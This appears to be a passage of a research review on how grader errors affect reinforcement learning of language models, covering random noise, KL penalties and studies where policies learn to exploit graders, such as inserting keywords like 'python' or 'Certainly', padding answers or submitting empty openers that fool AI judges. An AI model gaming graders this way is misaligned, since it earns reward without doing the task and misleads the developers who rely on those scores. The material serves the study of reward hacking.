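Sampling stops at the first pass, so the grader judges each answer only once. In the model of training, the grader can judge the same answer many times, with independent errors. A flawed answer passes 20% of the time and a sound one always passes, and this difference accumulates over many updates.

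Accuracy again has a ceiling if the grader's errors are not redrawn each time it grades an answer. Dorner and colleagues consider a grader whose verdict on a given answer never changes. They study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. As the penalty goes to zero, the best policy becomes identical to sampling from the starting model until an answer passes. Flawed answers that pass get the same reward as sound ones, so the reward does not favor the sound ones. For the lenient grader, accuracy would end at 9%.

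Test suites and answer checkers give the same verdict each time they grade the same answer. Their errors can still act much like errors redrawn at random for each grading, because a model rarely writes the same long solution twice. If the flawed answers they miss have nothing in common, a flawed method will pass in some versions and fail in others, so it will earn less reward on average than a sound one. The random-error model is therefore a fair approximation only when a grader that passes one flawed answer is no more likely to pass similar ones.

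### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against tests to get the correct verdict, then randomly flipped verdicts at chosen rates. They used groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. For each setting, they did five runs of 1,410 steps and measured the share of 594 held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

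| J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. Training against a grader that rejects 70% of correct programs still improved the model by 3.2 points, and training against one that passes 70% of wrong programs improved it by 1.8.

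The theory predicts that order, but Rad and colleagues explain it with the wrong part of the theory. They attribute the advantage of false alarms to the late-training rates, 1/t and 1/t², which favour the grader with only misses. The model was far from that stage, since it still failed most problems, and early in training the equation favours the grader with only false alarms. For groups of eight and a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the predicted starting speeds are 61%, 33% and 27% of the clean speed for the three noisy settings with positive J. The measured gains were 73%, 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The comparison is rough because real problems vary widely in difficulty, but the predicted and measured orders match.

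With J at only −0.1, the equation predicts a loss of less than one point, much smaller than the collapse in the last row. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which ran past the length limit and automatically scored zero. That would have added false alarms and lowered J further. The experiment supports a change of direction near J = 0, but it provides little evidence about how fast a model deteriorates below that point.

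It also leaves open the claim about where training eventually ends up. When training ended, all the runs with positive J were still improving or had not clearly levelled off, and the noisier ones finished lower. Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the runs would eventually have reached the same level.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested another form of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 attempts per problem. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for all 16 attempts together, so passes became failures and vice versa. The score was the average share of tests passed on 90 held-out problems, with a penalty for answers without a code block.

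Late in training, the clean runs averaged 0.890. Runs with up to 20% of groups inverted, which corresponds to J = 0.6, averaged within one point of that. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%. In a separate comparison of each run's best score, the loss was 8.3 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. These averages are uncertain because each setting had three to six runs. The 95% confidence interval at 20% noise ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the paper does not establish that 20% noise is harmless.

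Inverting all the grades in a group is also a mild kind of error. It reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If a share h of groups is inverted, the average advantage is 1 − 2h times its clean value, which is J again. A group whose attempts are all correct provides no training signal, whether or not it is inverted. If the grader instead flipped each attempt's grade separately with probability 10%, equally good answers would get different grades in about 81% of such groups.

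The experiments also suggest that a model can learn different amounts from two graders with the same error rates, depending on whether their errors fall together. At 10% noise, the best Qwen3 8B score averaged 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted individual attempts, and 0.854 when they flipped individual test results, compared with 0.900 without noise. GLM4 9B also did worse when errors affected attempts separately, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

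Plesner and colleagues also varied the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, in 25 combinations, but their design can't show which error does more damage. For each group of 16 attempts, the program made one random decision about false alarms and another about misses, and applied both to every attempt. If neither error occurred, the advantages were correct. If both occurred, they were reversed. If only one occurred, every attempt got the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from that group, whether the attempts were all marked as passing or all as failing. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the training signal the same.

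The scores support this. A false-alarm rate of 50% with a miss rate of 5% gave 0.896, against 0.878 with the rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the order reversed, with 0.860 for more false alarms and 0.886 for more misses. Each combination had a single random seed, so gaps of this size can easily arise by chance. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice that developers should put precision first, which would mean avoiding misses even if that causes more false alarms. The paper's current version says the test cannot support ranking one kind of error above the other.

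The two results at J = 0.3 are therefore the more direct comparison. False alarms did less harm than misses there, but both results come from one small model that solved few of its problems, and misses should do the most harm in that situation.

### Fixed budgets, KL penalties and model families

A delay in learning matters little if training can continue, but a great deal if the run stops on schedule, because the model then finishes with a lower score. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, introducing random misses and random false alarms separately, at rates of 20% and 50%. The errors slowed learning, but final performance was generally similar to that of clean training, though Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo ended lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers.

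A KL penalty makes part of the loss from grading errors permanent. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. When J is positive, the share of flawed outputs ends below its starting value but above zero, and it ends higher when J is smaller. Longer training doesn't change where it settles.

Random grading errors can greatly reduce the accuracy that training reaches. In the simple objective that Dorner and colleagues study, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. With redrawn errors, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a sound answer by e^(J/β). Suppose 2% of answers are sound at the start and β is 0.2, a deliberately heavy penalty. An error-free grader would raise accuracy to 75%, but either of the two graders with J = 0.8 would raise it only to 53%. The penalty also limits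 the damage from a bad grader, because a negative J can no longer push accuracy to zero.

Training length and the KL penalty help explain why studies of randomly flipped grades disagree. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but lacked clipping, the usual limit on how much a single update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with random errors by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training method.

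The effect of grading errors depends on the model too. In work by Lv and colleagues, also covered in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the grader inverted its verdicts on 40% of the questions. Clean training brought it to 75.9%. With 50% inverted, where J is zero, it did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, although J was still 0.4 and the equation predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Plesner and colleagues saw no such collapse on a graduate-level science test, where Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.603 with 30% noise and 0.600 without. They ran each setting once and used a different training algorithm from Lv and colleagues.

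Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. The J result predicts no systematic gain from random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the Qwen model's scores. One proposal is that clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that it could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group found that random rewards also improved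 other model families and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. Any of these effects could make a grader look more useful than its J warrants, so a developer testing a noisy grader also needs a comparison run with random rewards.

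## What a model learns when missed flaws follow a pattern

Graders often repeat their mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic when its probability depends on features of the question or the output, not only on whether the output is sound. A policy can learn to produce or avoid the features that trigger such an error, so the grader's error rates change during training.

### Why misses grow and false alarms shrink

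Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sound and 5% contain the word "certainly", with no connection between the two. The grader is perfect except that it passes every answer containing the word. Answers with the word always pass, and the others pass 20% of the time. The miss rate starts at 5%, the share of flawed answers that contain the word, so J is 0.95.

We can treat training as a series of rounds in which answers with and without the word become more or less common in proportion to their pass rates. We hold accuracy at 20% for now, assuming that a model picks up a word faster than it learns arithmetic. Each round multiplies the odds of the word by five, so over four rounds the miss rate rises from 5% to 21%, 57%, 87% and 97%.

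If the grader instead rejects every answer containing the word, the same process removes the word from the model's answers. The false-alarm rate is then the share of sound answers that contain the word, so it also falls to zero. Real training takes many small steps, but the directions are the same. Training therefore makes exploitable misses more frequent but reduces systematic false alarms, as long as the policy has another way to give a sound answer.

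The two effects also differ in size. Suppose a share *a* of answers is sound, whether or not they have the feature. The miss then raises the pass rate of answers with the feature by 1 − *a*, and the false alarm lowers it by *a*. At 20% accuracy, these gaps are 80 and 20 percentage points. A model should therefore learn a loophole faster than it learns to avoid a false alarm on a task that it mostly fails.

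Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for such changes. Let q be the share of outputs with a feature, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. For a feature that an output either has or lacks, the rule is:

change in q = q(1 − q) × (average ω with the feature − average ω without it)

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of a trait. The factor q(1 − q) is zero when no output has the feature, so a loophole cannot spread if the policy never produces an output that uses it, however much reward it would earn. The factor is also zero when every output has the feature, so training cannot remove a false alarm that every sound output triggers.

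A feature can become more common in a model's answers without causing the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, no run did. The grader made no errors, but the model still learned the habit because following the suggestion often led to a correct answer.

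The equation's ω comes from comparing the model before and after an update, so the equation can account for past changes but cannot forecast where training will end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### An early comparison in games

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how missed flaws and false alarms affect game-playing agents that follow written instructions. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, scored how closely an agent's behaviour matched the current instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained with these scores did 41% to 49% worse than an agent rewarded for exploring. They also did worse than an agent with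 no extra reward.

To separate the errors, the researchers built an accurate scorer and made two flawed versions of it. One version withheld the reward at some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward at some other places on the map. The agents' scores dropped more with these stray rewards, which are missed flaws, than with the withheld ones.

The comparison is uneven because removing a given percentage of a few subgoals is a much smaller change than adding rewards to the same percentage of a whole map. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that genuine rewards were extremely rare in their games, which may exaggerate the harm from misses. Their theory shows that misses raise an upper bound on how far the agent falls short, while false alarms don't change it, but the agent's actual shortfall can be anywhere below that bound.

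### Errors planted in a perfect grader

Egashira and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same addition and subtraction problems they had used to test random errors. A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the training reward. They added systematic errors to this checker, trained each model for 500 steps, and tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

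| Error planted in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: passes 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
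| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false alarms did little lasting harm to Qwen. OLMo finished about nine points below clean training under one of the two formatting rules, so its delay had not ended by step 500.

A much harsher rule rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-alarm rate began near 100% and fell quickly once the models found ways around the rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than under the formatting rules.

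Training plateaued or collapsed when the grader was deliberately made to miss certain flaws. When it accepted nearly correct answers, its miss rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. After that, all four attempts at a problem usually passed, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled.

The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau. The models opened with the word and their working was still mostly correct, but they no longer needed to be right to be rewarded. Qwen could still solve 90% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 91% after clean training, so it had mainly lost reliability. Its gain from training may also be smaller than it looks, because the untrained model already solved 53.3% of the problems at a lower sampling temperature, which makes outputs less random.

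With the "python" rule, the models wrote code-like text and then made up a number as the code's output. On the sample problem, the model answered −33.05, but the correct answer is 79.637. Accuracy fell far below its starting level.

The J result for random errors cannot explain this collapse. A grader that never rejects a sound answer has f = 0, so J equals 1 − m and cannot fall below zero. The random-error equation therefore predicts no decline with such a grader, whatever its miss rate.

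The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but the effect of a particular rule depended on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" rule had no effect on it, as the Price equation would predict. Accepting near misses made that model collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

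Some features are also hard to learn even when they occur. When the grader passed any wrong answer within a certain length range, the miss rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The miss rate rose to about 50% for some ranges, especially those around 300, close to the length answers reached under clean training.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage:

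C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain feature t

Here A* is the advantage that an error-free grader would give the output. Suppose two of four attempts at a problem are sound. Each sound answer then has an advantage of 1, and each flawed one has −1. If the feature appears in both of the sound answers and one of the flawed ones, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means that outputs with the feature tend to be better than other attempts at the same problem.

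The researchers then tested 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs before training. For each phrase they trained a separate model against a grader that passed anything containing it. Four examples show the main outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
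| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they started out fairly rare, because they fitted naturally into correct working. The model began to write "add X to the result" at each addition, kept getting many answers right, and reached a plateau. "Reason step by" came from the prompt's instructions, which the model learned to repeat endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" disappeared, and training went about as well as with a clean grader.

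That disappearance conflicts with the simple model of rounds, which predicts that the phrase should spread, since every answer containing "let me verify" passed and so never had a negative advantage. Egashira and colleagues say that the true reward did not reinforce the phrase. A fuller explanation may be that the phrase belonged to a style of answer that usually failed. When the grader rejected answers in that style that lacked the phrase, the updates would have made the whole style rarer, and the phrase with it, because a neural network cannot change the probability of one output without affecting similar ones.

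According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. These four phrases do not fit that rule. "Let me verify" has a negative product and did no visible harm, while the two phrases with positive products each lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The sign of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency have to be considered separately. The tests also covered a narrow range of frequencies, in which even a "rare" phrase appeared in about one output in twenty.

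Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. To calculate it, a developer needs an error-free grader and has to know which feature the faulty grader rewards, and a developer who had both would usually fix the faulty grader.

### Loopholes that work only some of the time

The "python" keyword caused collapse when it always worked. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below the clean result. When the keyword worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal.

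Conditional advantage is calculated from the verdicts of an error-free grader, so it does not change with how often the keyword works. It therefore cannot explain the last result, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to a conditional advantage that was too low.

Comparing pass rates explains the results better. An answer with an invented number is almost always wrong, so it passes about as often as the keyword works. An honest answer passes as often as the model is right, so honest answers can't pass more often than a keyword that always works. If the keyword works 80% of the time, honest answers eventually pass more often, since clean training brought the two models to 86% and 94% accuracy. If it works 50% of the time, honest answers pass more often from early in training, probably before use of the keyword has had time to spread.

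"Certainly" is different because the model can combine it with correct working. If the word triggers a pass only some of the time, an answer with both the word and the right number passes more often than one with the word alone, so the model still gains from being right. This fits the finding that the plateaus rose as the planted errors became less reliable.

### A lopsided tolerance for near misses

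Egashira and colleagues also tried a one-sided tolerance for near misses, so that the grader accepted wrong answers only above the correct value, or only below it. This rule passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training than the symmetric rule but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo.

This is probably because the two rules make different guesses safest. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a model can only estimate it roughly. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model is most likely to pass by aiming at 100, but it gets no reward for being more precise within that range. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 puts the model at the edge of the accepted range. Aiming at 105 is safer, so the grader rewards the model for consistently overestimating.

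### How often a perfect grader had to step in

Egashira and colleagues next replaced the faulty grader with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader once every ten steps turned the plateaus into delays but only slightly slowed the "python" collapse. They had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse.

In most cases the models kept using the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty grader's miss rate still rose to 100%. Once that grader passed everything, all further learning came from the steps with the perfect grader.

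### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an AI judge for open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (general instructions) and HealthBench (health questions). One judge scored each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge added 0.5 if it found a target feature in the answer, regardless of the answer's quality. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a rigid output format.

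In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the step when the biased score had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

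| Dataset | Planted feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Phrases of blessing | Never | – |
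| HealthBench | Rigid format | Never | – |

The odds ratio serves a similar purpose to conditional advantage. Features that tended to appear in poor answers, such as self-praise, took longest to spread. Wang and colleagues report that this relationship held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures contradict this. They reran two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the specific words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the rigid format on VerInstruct, yet hacking began much sooner with the words (steps 133 and 70) than with the format (steps 316 and 262). The evidence for the relationship therefore comes mostly from the two self-praise runs.

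A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, but how fast the feature then spread seemed to depend on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. With the standard bonus, the specific words went from 20% to 60% of HealthBench answers in 18 steps.

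Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features were too rare in those kinds of answers. They expect that longer training might have uncovered these biases. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The self-praise run began exploiting its bias late but still ended at 36.1, the lowest of the three hacked runs.

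### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while misses that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger erode accuracy gradually or do only bounded harm. The error rate determines how large the harm is within each of these cases.

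The planted errors support the first half of that sentence. A grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random left Qwen at 82.2%, while the "python" rule, which passed very few wrong answers at the start of training, brought it down to 0.6%. The lopsided tolerance did more harm than the symmetric one, so a developer who checked only the miss rate before training would have ranked these graders in the wrong order.

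Whether the "python" rule caused collapse, a long delay or almost no harm depended only on how often the keyword worked. The overall miss rate at the start is a poor predictor of the outcome, but the pass rate of answers that use the loophole matters a great deal, because the policy settles on the loophole only if it scores better than honest work.

The error rate also matters when errors depend on the question, because a policy cannot choose which questions it receives. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The replacements did somewhat less damage than entirely wrong answers would have, because 16.4% of them turned out to be correct.

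The evidence for the survey's conclusion is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. No one has yet extended the J analysis to errors that a policy can learn to trigger under GRPO, so there is no formula for making a forecast from a loophole's frequency, its pass rate and its effect on accuracy.

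## Training against real judges, rubrics and test suites

Researchers who plant an error in a grader usually choose one that a policy can learn to exploit, but ordinary graders have whatever flaws their makers missed. Several teams have trained policies against ordinary graders and used stronger graders to estimate the true reward. Some policies exploited AI judges to the point of no longer answering the question. A careful study of ordinary code tests found no comparable damage, although the tests passed many wrong programs.

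### The same rubrics under a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. The medical runs lasted about 475 steps. The researchers measured the true reward by having a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers.

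Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. These two figures are shares of all verdicts, because they add up to 100% with the 82.9% agreement. The paper calls them error rates, but the miss rate must be higher than 10.3%.

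The training reward rose sharply with the weak judge, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The two scores rose together when the model was trained against the strong judge.

The researchers also checked what the policy was gaining reward for. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the training judge had started crediting since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges rejected.

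| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave nearly the same result with the weak judge in medicine. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored them higher than the 7-billion-parameter policy.

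These shares exaggerate the judge's error rate, because a criterion that the judge credits by mistake at one check but not at the one before counts as newly credited. Such mistakes continue after the policy stops improving, and then make up a larger share of the new credits. Part of the rise from 39% to 65% could therefore come from slower real progress. The divergence between the training reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence of exploitation because it doesn't depend on this count.

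A separate test on the medical benchmark HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, showed the same difference between the judges. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain but still scoring higher than before training. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The panel still rejected some of the credits that the strong judge gave, but these rejections are harder to interpret because the panel may sometimes have been wrong. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and scientific experts, the strong judge scored about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The three panel members scored between 79 and 81, and their unanimous verdicts did no better.

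### Three kinds of miss

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of miss were about equally common. The examples below all use an invented criterion, "advises stopping ibuprofen and testing kidney function".

| Kind of miss | Share | Example of an answer that wrongly gets credit |
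|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It advises stopping ibuprofen but mentions no test |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | It warns of kidney damage, and the judge assumes that it recommends a test |
| The judge accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | It recommends a general check-up |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. In all three kinds, the judge gives credit to an answer that comes close to a criterion without meeting it. A policy can come close to more criteria by writing more, and the medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

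### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers looked for a sign of trouble that needed no outside judge. They showed the policy each question together with its rubric and collected ten answers. They then computed the probability that the policy assigned to those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

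gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy, without seeing the rubric, becomes more likely to write the answers it would write if it saw the rubric.

Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, the gap was smallest at the check where the panel's score peaked. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, it was smallest 75 steps before the score peaked.

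The signal was accurate, but using it would have made little difference in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

The method also needs a policy that can already write good answers when given the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could do this before any training, scoring 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric in its prompt, more than any trained version scored without it. Because the gap measures progress towards the rubric, a developer cannot use it to detect anything the rubric leaves out.

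### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

The policy trained with the strong judge gained little from errors in applying the rubrics, but the rubrics were incomplete. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubrics.

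The panel also rated the medical answers on several seven-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge.

In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As with the planted medical errors, even a perfect judge could not penalise a mistake that no criterion covered.

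The instructions for the comparison without rubrics may account for part of the result. The judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. The researchers also did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so the link between the missing penalties and the fall in quality is a correlation. They ran each configuration only once.

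### Judges that tested well and trained badly

Mathematics problems have reference answers, so grading them takes less judgment than applying a medical rubric. Judges still failed in training, including some that had done well in earlier tests.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage grader. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a small AI judge reconsidered only those that the checker had rejected. The judge could therefore correct the checker's false alarms, but it could also add missed flaws. The researchers compared several judges, using GPT-4o for the true reward:

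| Second-stage judge | Correct answers it rejected | Its passes that were right | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Best benchmark average of 55.0 |
| Untuned 1.5B model | 51% | 68% | Best average of 57.3, no exploitation |
| Same model, fine-tuned to grade | 38% | 73% | Best average of 55.6, exploited after about 450 steps |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning | 22% | 90% | No exploitation |

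The two middle columns cover only answers that the checker had rejected. Fine-tuning improved the judge on both measures, but training with it went worse. The training reward surged at around step 450, and GPT-4o's score for the policy later fell steeply. The policy had begun to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. On a second mathematics dataset, the tuned judge lowered the benchmark average from 58.7 to 55.5.

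To see why, Huang and colleagues tested the judges on 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning raised the share of empty symbols that passed from 23.6% to 29.5%, but lowered the share of gibberish that passed from 20.8% to 10.6%. The untuned judge therefore had similar weaknesses, but the policy did not exploit them. The researchers suggest that the policy was not strong enough. That explanation is incomplete, because the same starting policy exploited very similar weaknesses in the tuned judge.

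Huang and colleagues also added the original question to the tuned judges' prompt. Experiments in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this could matter a great deal. The team ran them after one of its own training runs collapsed. In that run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of empty openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge kept passing. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point also surged, which did not happen in a normal run.

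Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, such as a blank space or a colon, to questions from five datasets. They also measured how well the judges agreed with human labels on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses passed |
|---|---|---|
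| Specialised grader (Multi-sub RM) | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it passed five times as many empty responses. This weakness could not show up in the agreement test because all 500 answers in it were genuine attempts. A model in training can produce kinds of output that the test's designers did not think to include.

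Miss rates also varied with the type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet passed under 1% of the empty responses to general questions but 28% of those to competition mathematics problems. Removing the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, lowered its miss rate on the MATH benchmark from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of open-domain questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

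Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B passed only 0.4% of empty symbols. The same model looked nearly useless in the other study, probably because the teams used different prompts. The added question may therefore explain part of the harm that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning.

The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, again adding the question to the verifier's prompt, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. They attribute this to xVerify-3B not writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a misleading answer to influence.

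### When the stronger judge fails too

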